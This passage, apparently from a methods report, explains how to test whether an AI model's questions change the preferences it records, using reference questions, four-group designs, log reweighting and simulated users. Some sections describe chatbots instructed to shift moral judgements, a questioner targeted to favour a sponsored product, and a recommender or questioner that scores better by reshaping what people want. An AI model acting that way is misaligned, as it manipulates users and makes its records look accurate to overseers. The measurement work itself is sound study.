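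In the rail example, a traveller who answers £30 and then £20 might value a bed at £30 and have overstated its advantage by £20, or value it at £70 and have understated its advantage by £20. Knowing how the assistant chose the second question doesn't help the analyst decide which is true.

This doesn't help a tester who estimates each person's weights separately and then compares the averages of two arms, because the bias shows up when the estimates are averaged over many people. The argument is more useful when the analyst fits one model to everyone. If the travellers all have the same weights, fitting a single pair to all their answers gives exactly £30 and £20. If their weights differ, the model must also describe how they vary, or pooling will produce the underestimate described above.

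Danaf, Guevara and colleagues (2020), in *Endogeneity in adaptive choice contexts*, extended the argument to people who choose from a series of menus. For the argument to hold, the first menus must not depend on the person's preferences, and the analysis must include all the choices that the program used to select later menus.

They tested these conditions by simulating 10,000 people who chose between monthly travel plans. The first two menus were random, and later ones offered the plans that each person seemed most likely to want. Access to public transport was worth $100 a month on average. The researchers estimated its value at $96 from the first three menus, but at $191 from the third alone. The error shrank as they added later menus, and with menus 3 to 16 this estimate was right, although some others were still off.

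Hauser and Toubia's simulation of 1,000 identical people violated the second condition, because ACA used the importance ratings to choose comparisons but the analysis left those ratings out. However, the simulations that gave a bias of 4.21 points included the ratings, so omitting them can't fully explain the bias.

The larger difficulty for an audit is the first term of the likelihood, in which an answer depends only on the current question and the person's weights, not on earlier questions. Danaf and colleagues say that they assume stable preferences and that models of this kind usually leave out learning and fatigue.

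Neither group of researchers was testing for influence, so what follows is an inference from their assumptions. An audit tries to find out whether earlier questions change later answers, but this model assumes they don't. If questions about comfort made travellers keener on beds, the analyst would conclude that they had always valued beds highly. The estimate could even have a narrow margin of error, because people who had been swayed might answer very consistently.

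The model can still serve as a null hypothesis. If earlier questions have no effect and the rest of the model is right, the estimates from two large arms should differ only by chance. A clear gap would show that some assumption is wrong, but this could be the assumption of no influence or the assumption that a bed and a shower together are worth the sum of their separate values.

### Separating the artefact from influence

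A tester can estimate the gap to expect without influence by simulating the whole experiment. The simulated respondents need fixed preferences and errors that do not depend on earlier questions. They answer under both policies, with the same number of questions and method of analysis as in the real study. The average gap over many runs is the expected artefact. If each run has as many people per arm as the real experiment, the spread of the gaps also shows how much the result could vary by chance.

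The fixed arm is the natural source for the simulated preferences, since people's answers there didn't affect which questions they got. But the estimates for individuals contain error, so they vary more than people's real preferences do, and copying that variation would exaggerate the downward bias in a pooled analysis. Hauser and Toubia estimated that errors in the laptop bag experiment were 16% larger for ACA's comparisons than for the fixed ones, so a tester who took the error size from the fixed arm could underestimate the inflation. It is safer to try a range of plausible values and report how much the expected gap changes. The same approach can work for a language model that writes its own questions, although realistic replies are harder to simulate.

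The next step is to subtract the expected gap from the observed one. Hauser and Toubia didn't do this, but it can be done roughly from their figures. Their simulations suggest that the artefact inflates weights by about 12% to 18%. Subtracting that from the observed 42% leaves 24 to 30 percentage points unexplained.

The artefact explains even less of the change in the handle's value. If it had inflated the handle's weight by 18% and the price weight by only 11%, the value would have risen from $15.54 to about $16.50, well short of $27.91.

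Some of the remaining difference could be chance, since each arm had only 80 to 90 people. Influence is also possible. Hauser and Toubia mention an earlier suggestion that people try to use the whole answer scale. If so, someone who sees one near-tie after another might exaggerate small differences, and so answer the same comparison differently than they would after a more varied set. ACA's opening questions about importance could also have affected later answers.

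Another way to remove the artefact is to add a third arm, in which each person gets the exact list of questions that the adaptive policy chose for somebody else. The questions then can't depend on the errors or tastes of the person answering them. Hauser and Toubia did the equivalent in the last row of their simulations, where they drew both new errors and new tastes for the same questions, and neither bias was significant. If this arm still differed clearly from the fixed arm, the difference could not be due to how the policy selects questions for each person. But the third arm can't show what happens when a policy tailors its questions to the person answering.

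The most direct check is to compare raw answers to items that everyone gets in the same form, which doesn't require estimating any weights. This would reveal answer change but not selective coverage.

Dahan and colleagues included suitable items, which they used to test how well each method predicted people's choices. After the main questions, everyone answered four more comparisons, then had $100 to spend on one of five bags and kept the change. If the adaptive questions had really raised the value people placed on a handle from about $15 to $28, more people in the adaptive arm should have bought a bag with a handle, provided that some of the five bags had handles and others didn't.

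## A fixed set of questions held back as a reference

The four comparisons and the $100 purchase at the end of the laptop bag experiment formed a *reference protocol*, a fixed set of questions that the policy under test does not choose and that everyone answers in the same form. The policies can ask any questions beforehand, so the design works even for two AI interviewers that share no questions.

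### Two uses for the same answers

A tester can compare the reference answers between arms to see whether the questioning changed people. The tester can also compare each person's recorded preference with their reference answers to see whether the record is accurate.

Selective coverage can pass the first check and fail the second. Suppose 400 of 1,000 travellers want the sleeper, 600 want the coach, and no questions can change their minds. The travellers are split at random into two groups of 500, each questioned by a different version of the assistant. The first version asks only whether they would like to lie flat, and records the sleeper for everyone who says yes. The second asks only whether they would like to save £70, and records the coach for everyone who says yes. Most people like both comfort and money, so 450 in the first group say yes, including everyone who wants the sleeper,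 and 475 in the second say yes, including everyone who wants the coach. Both groups then answer the reference question, whether they would book the coach at £40 or the sleeper at £110.

| | Asked only about lying flat | Asked only about saving £70 |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded as wanting the sleeper | 90% | 5% |
| Chose the sleeper in the reference question | 40% | 40% |
| Record agrees with the reference answer | 50% | 65% |

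The first check finds nothing, because the questioning changed nobody's preferences. The second shows that half the records in one arm and about a third in the other are wrong.

With answer change, the arms can differ even when the records are accurate. In the original travel example, 200 of the 1,000 travellers went along with whatever the assistant asked about. If the assistant records the ticket they pick after its questions, and they pick the same ticket again in the reference question, every record is accurate, but the arms still differ by 20 points. A developer who checked only accuracy would miss this difference.

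The reference question also has to be a fresh question rather than a request to approve the record, because people often miss mistakes when they review something. In a pilot for their experiment on clarifying questions, Zheng and colleagues showed 21 people three plans each. Only six noticed that one plan broke a requirement in the instructions, and only one spotted a factual error in another plan.

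### GPT-4 asks about articles, bread and email addresses

Li and colleagues carried out both checks in their 2023 study, an early direct test of whether a language model's questions influence people. Each of their 388 participants worked on one of three subjects: which online articles they would read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which strings of text look like valid email addresses. GPT-4 questioned some participants, using invented cases, yes/no questions or open-ended questions. Others wrote a paragraph about their preferences, and some in the articles group labelled existing examples. Everyone then gave yes/no answers to a fixed set of items on their subject.

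The fixed questions served mainly to check accuracy. GPT-4 read each person's transcript or paragraph and estimated the probability that the person would say yes to each fixed question. If it estimated 80%, it scored 0.8 when the person said yes and 0.2 when they said no. In the version Li and colleagues published in 2025, open-ended questions led to better predictions than people's own paragraphs for articles and emails, and to about equally good ones for the bread scenarios.

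A score like this depends on both what the system asks and how it interprets the answers. One participant said that an email address didn't need a period after the @ sign, then accepted an address ending in "domain.edu". GPT-4 predicted the acceptance from the transcript, but the newer GPT-4o, given the same transcript, did not. A tester comparing questions should therefore use the same predictor in every arm.

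An average score can also hide a bad interview. After a participant mentioned post-apocalyptic fiction, the open model Mixtral asked about it for more than ten turns. When the person asked to talk about running instead, Mixtral asked whether running could help with emergency preparedness. Li and colleagues still found Mixtral about as good a questioner as GPT-4 overall.

To check for influence, they compared the share of people who said yes to each item after talking to GPT-4 with the share among people who had written a paragraph. On a graph with one point per item, the points lay close to the line where the two shares are equal, and Li and colleagues concluded that there was no effect. The numbers of participants allow a rough calculation of what they could have missed, assuming that about half the people say yes to an item:

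| Subject | Items | Wrote a paragraph | Questioned by GPT-4 | 95% margin of error for one item | Gap with an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articles | 16 | 30 | 92 | ±21 points | 29 points |
| Stealing bread | 28 | 30 | 91 | ±21 points | 29 points |
| Email addresses | 54 | 26 | 58 | ±23 points | 33 points |

Averaging across all the items gives a more sensitive test. If each person's share of yes answers to the bread scenarios had a standard deviation of 20 points across people, the margin for the average share would be about ±8 points. But if GPT-4's questions made people more lenient about stealing from a large company and stricter about stealing from a neighbour, the average would hardly change.

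Writing a paragraph also makes people think about the subject, so comparing writing with chatting would not reveal an effect they share. Combining the three styles of questioning could hide effects that run in opposite directions. Li and colleagues don't say that they assigned people to methods at random, and they recruited some of the email participants from computer science programmes.

Participants could also look back at their earlier answers while they judged the items. The researchers told them to follow their intuition where it differed from those answers, but couldn't check whether they did. Anyone who set aside their intuition to stay consistent with their earlier answers made the record look more accurate than it was.

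The 2025 version reports the same influence check, with no new data. Follow-up projects such as *STaR-GATE* (2024) and *TO-GATE* (2025) have trained models to ask more useful questions, while most experiments on influence have studied chatbots told to persuade. Nobody appears to have repeated the check on a neutral questioner with enough people to detect a 10-point shift on a single item, about 390 per arm.

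### A survey that always came second

A larger study had a suitable reference but no comparison group. In *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026), Wuttke, Lang and colleagues had an AI system interview people in Germany about migration, by voice or chat, for about ten minutes on average. Afterwards, everyone answered all the migration questions from the German Longitudinal Election Study, a national survey. The analysis covered 571 people.

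The researchers wanted to show what conversations add to a standard survey, not to test whether the conversations influenced people's answers. Because the interview always came first, the data can't show what people would have said without it. For one question, people placed themselves on an 11-point scale from making immigration easier to restricting it. If the interview had moved everyone one point towards restriction, the researchers could not have detected it from the results.

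Wuttke and colleagues randomly assigned people to voice, to chat or to a choice between them, but all three groups had the interview, so there was no group without it for comparison. Comparing participants with the national survey's own respondents wouldn't help much either, because the participants came from online panels.

Wuttke and colleagues acknowledge that people took the survey "in a primed state" and recommend randomizing the order of the interview and survey in future. Half the respondents would then take the survey first, and their answers would show how people respond without having been interviewed. This needs no extra questions, but dropout could bias the comparison. Of the 1,039 people in the original experiment, 55% were included in the final analysis. The researchers couldn't match the interview and survey records of about a quarter, who had to type in an identification number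 by hand. Others left before finishing, mostly in the voice group. If the order were randomized, people who abandoned the interview would already have answered the survey in the survey-first group but not in the interview-first group.

### When measuring first changes the answer

Testers often also want reference answers from before the questioning. These show whose answers changed, and they make the comparison more precise. If people's first and second answers have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the first roughly halves the number of people the test needs. But answering a question once may change how a person answers it the next time.

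Survey researchers use the term *panel conditioning* for changes that earlier rounds of a survey cause in its participants. Health researchers have studied the related *question-behaviour effect*, in which asking people about something they do changes whether they do it.

Estimates vary for how much asking people about a behavior changes it. *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015) combined 116 published tests and found an average effect of 0.24 standard deviations. For something that half of people do anyway, that would mean about 11 more people in every 100 doing it. *Asking questions changes health-related behavior* (Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2020) combined 43 randomized trials with about 104,000 people and found an effect of 0.06 standard deviations, or about 3 more people in every 100.

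Even that may be too high. The effect was −0.02 (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.04) in the six trials whose researchers had registered their plans in advance, and 0.09 in the other 37. Miles and colleagues also found signs that studies with positive results were more likely to be published.

Some studies report lasting changes. *Using the question-behavior effect to change multiple health behaviors* cites one in which asking students whether they intended to exercise raised their reported exercise two months later by 12%, and another in which questions about drinking cut alcohol consumption by 18% after a year. But a trial more like a real panel gives little support for large effects. Researchers interviewed 92 young women every week for a year about pregnancy and contraception, and 94 others only at the beginning and end. When Miles and colleagues pooled this trial with three others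 on sexual behaviour, they found no clear effect (−0.07, with an interval from −0.19 to 0.05).

Evidence on opinions is more relevant to a test of recorded preferences. *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects* (Clifford, Sheagley and Piston, 2021) compared designs for survey experiments across six studies. Measuring opinions before as well as after the treatment made the estimates much more precise and introduced little or no bias. A partial replication with 13,163 US adults, *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, also favours measuring twice in most cases. But these experiments didn't involve long adaptive interviews, which give people more opportunity to reconsider an answer they have just given.

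### Four groups instead of two

The *Solomon four-group design*, which the psychologist Richard Solomon proposed in 1949, can separate the effect of measuring first from the effect of the questioning. It randomizes both. For the travel assistant, the letters in this table stand for the share of each group that chooses the sleeper in the final reference question:

| | Assistant asks its questions | Assistant asks nothing |
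|---|---|---|
| Reference question before and after | A | C |
| Reference question only after | B | D |

B − D is the assistant's effect on people who had not answered the reference question before, and A − C is its effect on people who had. If these differ, measuring first has changed the effect the tester wanted to measure. Statisticians call this an *interaction*.

*Can Research Assessments Themselves Cause Bias in Behaviour Change Trials?* (McCambridge, Butor-Bhavsar and colleagues, 2011) reviewed ten studies with this design. One was a Norwegian trial that trained secondary school students to teach their peers about sex. Only some students completed an 80-item questionnaire before the training. Six months later, the researchers asked 403 students who had been sexually active before the study whether they had used a condom the last time they had sex.

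| Comparison | What it estimates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A − C | Effect of training after the questionnaire | 70% − 51% = +19 points |
| B − D | Effect of training without the questionnaire | 43% − 52% = −9 points |
| C − D | Effect of the questionnaire without training | 51% − 52% = −1 point |
| (A − C) − (B − D) | Interaction | 19 − (−9) = 28 points |

If the researchers had given everybody the questionnaire, as in an ordinary trial, they would have concluded that the training worked, but without the questionnaire they would have found no benefit and possibly some harm. They thought the questionnaire had prepared students for the training by making them reflect on their own behaviour.

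That explanation is plausible, but the evidence is limited. If the students are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the interaction runs from about 7 to 49 points. The differences were smaller and no longer significant after 12 months, and the interaction was the only clear one that McCambridge and colleagues found for any behaviour. A trial of home visits to encourage Cherokee women to attend cervical screening found the opposite pattern. The visits raised attendance by 6 points among women whom the researchers had interviewed first and by 13 points among the others, although the interaction was not significant. The reviewers concluded that there were too few good studies to say whether measuring first biases trials. They found more evidence that it affects outcomes such as knowledge and intentions than behaviour, and a recorded preference is more like an intention.

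Interactions are hard to detect because their estimates combine the chance variation of all four groups. With the same total number of people, an interaction's standard error is twice that of the assistant's overall effect, so detecting an interaction of the same size takes four times as many people. For a 10-point effect near 50%, that is about 3,140 people instead of 785. The Solomon experiment in *Sports App Involvement and Core Literacy in Physical Education and Health* ended with 25 to 29 people per group. With groups that small, the estimated interaction for a yes/no question would have a margin of error of about ±38 points.

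A tester who only wants to know whether the assistant influences people can leave out the first measurement and compare groups B and D. The other two groups are worth including when the tester needs the earlier answers for another purpose, or when real users will have answered similar questions before they use the assistant.

### What the reference leaves out

The wording of a reference question also affects the answers. If the effect is the same in both arms, it doesn't change the gap between them, but it still distorts the accuracy check. For example, if the wording moves 8% of travellers from the coach to the sleeper, even a perfect record of their preferences will disagree with 8% of the reference answers. The tester can write several versions of the question, assign them at random, and see whether the same policy does better with each. This helps the tester choose between policies, even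 if no version is neutral.

A fixed set of questions also leaves out some concerns. On the 11-point scale from easier to stricter immigration, supporters of Germany's Social Democrats averaged 5.2 and supporters of the liberal FDP averaged 6.6, so their positions were fairly similar. But in Wuttke and colleagues' analysis of the interviews, social cohesion made up 19% of remarks on migration by Social Democrat supporters and 9% of those by FDP supporters. The scale can't be used to check a record of such concerns. Wuttke and colleagues suggest using open interviews to find out what people care about before writing a fixed questionnaire. If the questionnaire will serve as a reference, those interviews should be with people who aren't in the test.

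The reference can introduce considerations that the policies missed. In the study by Li and colleagues, people wrote a paragraph about their reading preferences and rated how well it covered them. The average rating was 5.3 out of 7, and it fell to 3.9 after they had seen the 16 articles. The articles revealed preferences that people had left out, but some people may have formed a preference only when they saw an article.

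More items would improve coverage but take respondents more time and effort. In the chat interviews of Wuttke and colleagues, answers got steadily shorter after about the tenth exchange, so a long reference protocol at the end may get careless replies. It may also make people drop out. *Balancing precision and retention in experimental design* points out that the usual argument for measuring people twice assumes that the extra questions don't reduce the sample.

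Rotating the items reduces the burden on each person. For example, the tester writes 28 items and gives each person a random seven. With 1,000 people per arm, 250 in each arm answer any given item, and the margin of error for the gap between arms on that item doubles from about ±4.4 to ±8.8 points. Averages for a whole arm still cover all 28 items. The loss is greater for the accuracy check, because seven answers are much weaker evidence of whether one person's record is right.

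### Asking later, and asking for a real choice

Reference questions asked straight after a conversation will pick up effects that might vanish by the next day. That is the right time to ask if Ana is going to book immediately, but if the assistant will use her record for years, the tester needs to ask again later.

Influence can last after a conversation ends. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) had 53 people rate moral scenarios, then discuss four with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgements and four with a control agent. The chatbot moved their ratings in the intended direction by about 0.7 to 1.6 standard deviations, and two weeks later the shifts were larger, at 1.0 to 2.1. Ratings of the control scenarios didn't change, so repeated rating alone can't explain the result. The study was small, and it tested deliberate persuasion, so neutral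 questions would probably have much weaker effects.

If people answer the reference questions both immediately and two weeks later, their first answers may affect their second. The tester can avoid this by randomly assigning each person to one of the two times. Some people will also drop out before a follow-up. In the Norwegian trial, 75% of students remained after six months and 68% after twelve, and the dropout rate appeared to differ between groups.

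Reference questions can also have real consequences, as the bag purchase did. The tester could pick one in 50 travellers at random, give each of them £110 to spend on the ticket they chose, and let them keep any change. With 1,000 travellers, this would cost £2,200. People who know that their choice may be carried out have a reason to answer carefully. But a real purchase doesn't undo earlier influence, as the choice between an e-book and $1 in Salvi and colleagues' experiment showed.

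Observing what people do, without asking them anything, avoids any effects from the wording of the reference questions or the effort of answering them. *The mere-measurement effect of patient-reported outcomes* recommends this for future trials that test whether questionnaires change patients. The railway's booking records could be used this way for the travel assistant, and would include travellers who left the conversation early. They would provide no information about people who didn't travel, or about trains that were already full.

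### Training on the reference

A reference protocol stops being independent once developers use it to improve the questioner. *STaR-GATE* trains a language model as a questioner, using conversations with simulated users, each based on a written description of a person. A second model that can see the description writes an ideal response to the user's request. The questioner receives a higher reward when its conversation makes that response more probable. After two rounds of training, the questioner's responses beat the original version's 72% of the time.

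In *STaR-GATE*, the description of the simulated user and the request determine the ideal response, so the questioner can't score better by changing what the user wants. If developers instead train on answers that real people give after the conversation, they lose this safeguard, and the questioner can score better by making people easier to predict.

Of the original 1,000 travellers, 300 always want the sleeper, 500 always want the coach and 200 can be swayed. Suppose a balanced set of questions identifies the first two groups perfectly but leaves the other 200 choosing at random. The assistant will guess about half of those 200 correctly, so about 90% of its records will match the reference answers. If it asks about comfort instead, all 200 choose the sleeper, and its records can match 100% of the reference answers. Training for accuracy would therefore favour the comfort questions. Comparing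 the arms would reveal the effect of those questions, because 50% of travellers would choose the sleeper instead of about 40%.

Developers can overfit to a reference without any training, by trying many versions. Suppose 20 versions of the assistant each get 70% of records right, and a developer tests each one by asking 100 travellers one reference question. The best of the 20 will score about 78% on average, by chance. Similarly, a developer who keeps changing the questions until the gap between arms is no longer significant may have found a lucky sample instead of a harmless policy.

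Rotating items from a large pool makes it harder to tailor a policy to particular questions, but a policy can still neglect subjects that the pool leaves out. For the final test, the developer needs new respondents and a second set of items that nobody has used for training or for choosing between versions. If the developer changes the assistant because of the results, testing the next version requires another new set.

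## Estimates from logs and simulated respondents

Recruiting new people to test every version of an assistant is slow and expensive. A developer may already have a million old conversations and can generate more with simulated travellers. The developer can use either source to estimate what answers a different policy would record, but the estimate depends on assumptions about answers that nobody gave.

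### Reweighting old conversations

Suppose the travel assistant asks each traveller about either comfort or price before the final choice between the coach and the sleeper. It picks the question partly at random and logs the probability of picking that question. *Inverse-propensity weighting* uses these probabilities to estimate what would have happened if the assistant had asked everyone about comfort. If a traveller had a 20% chance of being asked about comfort, and was asked, the analyst gives that traveller a weight of 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5, because they represent five similar travellers.

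The weights can correct for an assistant that treats people differently. Suppose the assistant recognises the original 300 sleeper loyalists from past bookings and asks 80% of them about comfort, but asks 20% of the other 700 travellers.

| Travellers | Asked about comfort | Of these, chose the sleeper | Weight | Weighted total for the sleeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 who always want the sleeper | 240 | 240 | 1.25 | 300 |
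| 500 who always want the coach | 100 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 200 who follow the questions | 40 | 40 | 5 | 200 |
| All 1,000 | 380 | 280 | | 500 |

In the raw log, 74% of the people asked about comfort chose the sleeper, compared with 10% of those asked about price, a gap of 64 points. Weighting changes these shares to 50% (500 out of 1,000) and 30%, which reduces the gap to 20 points, the true effect. If the assistant had asked *all* the sleeper loyalists about comfort, weighting could not have corrected the gap, because the log would contain no loyalists who had been asked about price.

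For a longer conversation, the analyst multiplies one ratio per turn:

weight = Π π_new(q_t | h_t) ÷ π_old(q_t | h_t), multiplied over all turns t.

Here q_t is the question at turn t, h_t is the conversation before it, and the two π terms are the probabilities that the new and old policies would ask that question at that point. The estimate is the average of weight × record over all logged conversations. The probabilities of the traveller's replies cancel because they are the same under both policies, given the same conversation so far.

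Unlike the usual models for conjoint data, the method therefore doesn't have to assume that earlier questions have no effect on later answers. If the log contains a final choice that everyone made, the estimate will include any change in answers, and if it contains the assistant's records, the estimate will also include selective coverage.

Randomly assigning people to a chatbot doesn't show what effect a particular kind of conversation has. *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (Fresh and Shin, 2026) gives the example of a therapist and an internet troll who are both randomly assigned to a rude chatbot. The therapist calms the conversation down and the troll escalates it, so the rudeness each person experiences depends partly on who they are. The same problem arose with the chatbots' sales tactics in the e-book experiment, and weighting doesn't solve it.

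### Why ten turns are so much harder than one

If the old policy had a 20% chance at each of ten turns of asking the question the new one would ask, a conversation that matches at all ten gets a weight of 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625. Only about one conversation in ten million will match. In a log of a million, there is a 90% chance that none will, in which case the estimated share choosing the sleeper will be 0%. If exactly one matches and that traveller chose the sleeper, the estimate will be 977%. These estimates would average out to the right answer over many logs, but a developer has only one log.

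Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of conversations keeps the estimate between 0% and 100%. But if only one conversation matches, the estimate must be either 0% or 100%.

The problem is milder when the policies are similar. Suppose every question is about comfort or price, and the old policy chose between them with equal probability. The table shows roughly how many new conversations would be as informative as 1,000 logged ones:

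| How often the new policy asks about comfort | After one turn | After ten turns |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 962 | 676 |
| 80% of the time | 735 | 46 |
| Always | 500 | 1 |

Researchers call this the "curse of horizon". Several refinements of the basic method are meant to reduce it, but *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) showed that two of the most popular aren't guaranteed to make estimates from a finite sequence less variable.

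Logs from a deterministic old policy are even less useful. *VISTA* always asks the question with the highest score, so every other question has zero probability of being asked. Its logs contain no examples of how people would have answered a different question at the same point. Before the conversations take place, a developer who wants usable logs has to set the assistant to choose some questions at random and record the probabilities.

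Language models choose their words with some randomness, but they can phrase the same question in thousands of ways, and each phrasing has a tiny probability. In *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) measured how this affects the likelihood ratios between old and new AI agents that browse a shop, look up facts or carry out tasks in text-based simulations. The ratios spanned 16 to 30 orders of magnitude.

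Liu, Xiong and colleagues then used reweighting to rank agents by predicted performance and compared the rankings with the agents' real performance. Ordinary weighting tended to reverse the real order, with an average rank correlation of −0.61. They had given the method the old model's exact word probabilities, which an outside auditor of a commercial chatbot would seldom have.

### Logs from a health coach and a tutor

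One way around the problem is to study a few broad decisions, one turn at a time. Ozolcer and Bae (2025) did this in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*. Seven students talked to a health coach built on a language model and rated 280 of its 350 responses. At each turn, the researchers considered only whether the coach used a tool, such as a web search, and whether its style was concise or detailed.

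On a combined measure of success and satisfaction, always using a tool scored an estimated 0.304 (95% interval 0.001 to 0.524), compared with 0.044 (−0.045 to 0.198) for never using one. The intervals overlap. For people with low health literacy and high confidence in their own abilities, always using a tool appeared to worsen results. But the study divided seven people into four groups, so at least one group had no more than one person.

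The coach hadn't logged its probabilities, so Ozolcer and Bae estimated them afterwards. Their estimates for tool use were off by about 16 percentage points on average. If a true probability of 20% is estimated as 36%, the weight falls from 5 to 2.8. They also capped the weights at 50, which affected very few turns in their data. A cap prevents extreme estimates but adds bias. In the ten-turn example above, a cap of 50 would change the estimate from 977% to 0.005%.

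Ozolcer and Bae take the conversation so far as given and estimate how a different decision at the current turn would change that turn's result. They make no claim about the long-run value of a policy. If an early question about legroom changes a traveller's choice eight turns later, an analysis like this will miss it.

*Counterfactual learning of new adaptive instructional policies using logged data* (2026) applies similar methods to a tutoring system that chooses how difficult each exercise should be. It also has to estimate the old policy, using each student's measured proficiency and the round of exercises. The fitted model also shows whether the tutor was adapting to students at all. An audit of an assistant could begin the same way, by checking which travellers get the comfort questions. But if the system also used information that the log leaves out, the estimated probabilities can't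 correct for it and the weights will be wrong.

### A variable the interviewer couldn't have changed

Records of human interviews usually don't include the probability that a given respondent was assigned to a given interviewer. Telephone interviewers who work during the day, for example, reach more older people. If older people report worse health, these interviewers will record worse health than their colleagues without having influenced anyone's answers. In the usual test for differences between interviewers, this would look like an interviewer effect.

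Elliott, West and colleagues (2022) propose a partial remedy in *The anchoring method*. The analyst chooses an *anchor*, a variable that is related to the answer of interest but that interviewers can't affect, and fits two equations together:

anchor = μ₁ + ε₁

answer = μ₂ + b + ε₂

The μ terms are averages, b is the interviewer's effect, and the ε terms are the person's own departures from the averages, which may be correlated. The interviewer's effect appears only in the second equation. If one interviewer's respondents have unusual anchors, their predicted answers are unusual too, and b includes only the remaining difference.

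Suppose one member of the rail company's staff records 60% of the travellers they interview as wanting the sleeper, and another records 40%. Last year's bookings, which neither interviewer could have affected, predict 58% for the first group and 42% for the second. The difference in who was interviewed then accounts for 16 of the 20 percentage points, and the other four could be due to the interviewers' influence or to chance.

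*The anchoring method* reports a test on a large US telephone survey, in which people rated their own health from poor to excellent. The anchor was a prediction of that rating from age, sex, race and whether the person had a college degree. Before anchoring, interviewers appeared to multiply the variance of a state's average rating by a mean of 2.06 across the 50 states and the District of Columbia. Anchoring reduced the mean to 1.51 and lowered the estimate in 45 of the 51 places. Ordinary statistical adjustment for the same four characteristics reduced the mean only to 1.85 and lowered the estimate in 31 places.

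A lower estimate isn't necessarily more accurate, because nobody knows the true interviewer effects in that survey. Simulations, where the researchers knew the true effects, provide stronger support.

The method needs an anchor variable that interviewers don't influence but that correlates strongly with the answer. The standard version also assumes that both variables follow normal distributions. Even age could fail the first condition if people misstate it when they like the interviewer. Elliott and colleagues say that anchoring can't replace random assignment, which also balances characteristics that nobody measured.

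For an AI assistant, bookings made before the first conversation would be a promising anchor, unlike a comfort rating given during the conversation, which the assistant's questions could have changed. Applying the method to AI would extend the original work, and it would still require several versions of the assistant to compare.

### Learning how preferences change

Reweighting works only where the old conversations resemble those the new policy would produce. A model of how people respond could in principle also give estimates for conversations unlike the old ones. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) presents an early method of this kind for systems that choose what content to show people.

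The method starts from a log of the lists that users saw and the items they picked. A neural network predicts what a user will prefer next from that user's history. Nobody can observe preferences directly, so the analyst assumes a rule for how preferences lead to choices, and trains the network until its predicted preferences would produce the choices in the log. To test a new recommender, the analyst uses it to generate a list, uses the network to simulate a choice, adds both to the history and repeats. This forecasts how preferences would develop under a recommender that no user has encountered.

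Preferences also change without a recommender, so the forecast needs a baseline. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues used a recommender that shows random items, and called the resulting changes "natural preference shifts". They asked how much users would have valued the items they picked if their preferences had developed under the random recommender instead. Their second baseline was users' initial preferences.

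They tested the method on simulated users with three recommenders. The first maximised engagement at each step, and the second maximised it over the long term. The third also aimed for the long term but got credit for items that users would have valued under the two baselines.

| Preferences used to value the items | One step at a time | Long term | Long term, with baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those users had when they picked the items | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
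| Those they started with | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Those they would have had with random items | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The ordinary long-term recommender got the most engagement by moving people towards preferences that were easier to satisfy. The choices it led them to make had slightly negative value when measured by their original preferences.

Those figures use the true rules that governed the simulated users. A developer would have only the network's estimates, which ranked the two long-term recommenders correctly but overestimated the harmful one's scores. Its three scores summed to 6.33, but the network estimated 8.91. When the researchers also used the network to train that recommender, the true sum was 3.36 and the estimate was 7.17. This may be because a recommender trained against a model can learn to exploit the model's mistakes.

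Carroll, Dragan and colleagues also designed the simulation so that a recommender could gain from shifting preferences, which won't be true in every setting. A random baseline may not be neutral either. If the travel assistant chose questions at random from a list of 15 about comfort and five about price, it would mostly ask about comfort.

Later work has developed learned simulators for other purposes. In the tests on AI agents, Liu and colleagues trained a model on old logs to predict what an agent would see after each action, then ran new agents inside it. The model's rankings of the agents had an average correlation of 0.82 with real performance, much better than reweighting. But most of the tests ranked only five versions of one agent, made by replacing different shares of its actions with random ones, and the confidence intervals were wide. Predicting the next page of a simulated shop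 is also easier than predicting how a question will affect someone's wishes. Nobody appears to have used such a model to estimate how an assistant's questions change real people's recorded preferences.

### Respondents whose preferences never change

With a simulated respondent, a tester can specify preferences before the conversation starts instead of inferring them. The same simulated traveller can then answer under two policies, with no memory of the first conversation during the second. The tester therefore observes both terms in Y(comfort) − Y(price) for each traveller and can see individual effects that would cancel in an average. If the traveller also answers every question honestly and consistently, answer change is impossible, and any systematic difference between the records must come from which questions the policy asked and how it interpreted the answers.

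The headphone study by Li used this design. The language model that made the recommendations saw each shopper's one answer but didn't know which product was sponsored. Li tested three sets of instructions for the questioner on the same 40 cases:

| Instructions to the questioner | Sponsored product chosen | Average change in utility from neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 40% | |
| Mildly commercial | 40% | 0 |
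| Targeted at the sponsor's strong point | 70% | −0.0547 |

The 95% interval for the last figure runs from −0.0828 to −0.0291. The mild instruction had no effect because in 39 of the 40 cases the questioner still asked about the two attributes that distinguished the products.

The sponsored product was the better choice for the shopper in 16 cases. With targeted questions, the recommender chose it in all 16, and also in 12 cases where the other product was better. Those 12 shoppers lost an average of about 0.18 each, and the other 28 lost nothing. A second language model made the same recommendation as the first from each of the 120 question-and-answer pairs, so the result doesn't depend on a quirk of one model.

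### Two shoppers who give the same answer

The two headphone shoppers described at the start gave the same answer but needed different products. Li's utility formula multiplies each attribute's score out of ten by its weight, adds the results, divides by ten, and subtracts the extra price divided by 400. Pair B costs 11 more than pair A, so the formula subtracts 0.0275 from its utility.

| | First shopper (68%, 22%, 10%) | Second shopper (22%, 68%, 10%) |
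|---|---|---|
| Pair A, scoring 9, 4 and 6 | 0.612 + 0.088 + 0.060 = 0.760 | 0.198 + 0.272 + 0.060 = 0.530 |
| Pair B, scoring 4, 10 and 6 | 0.272 + 0.220 + 0.060 − 0.0275 = 0.525 | 0.088 + 0.680 + 0.060 − 0.0275 = 0.801 |
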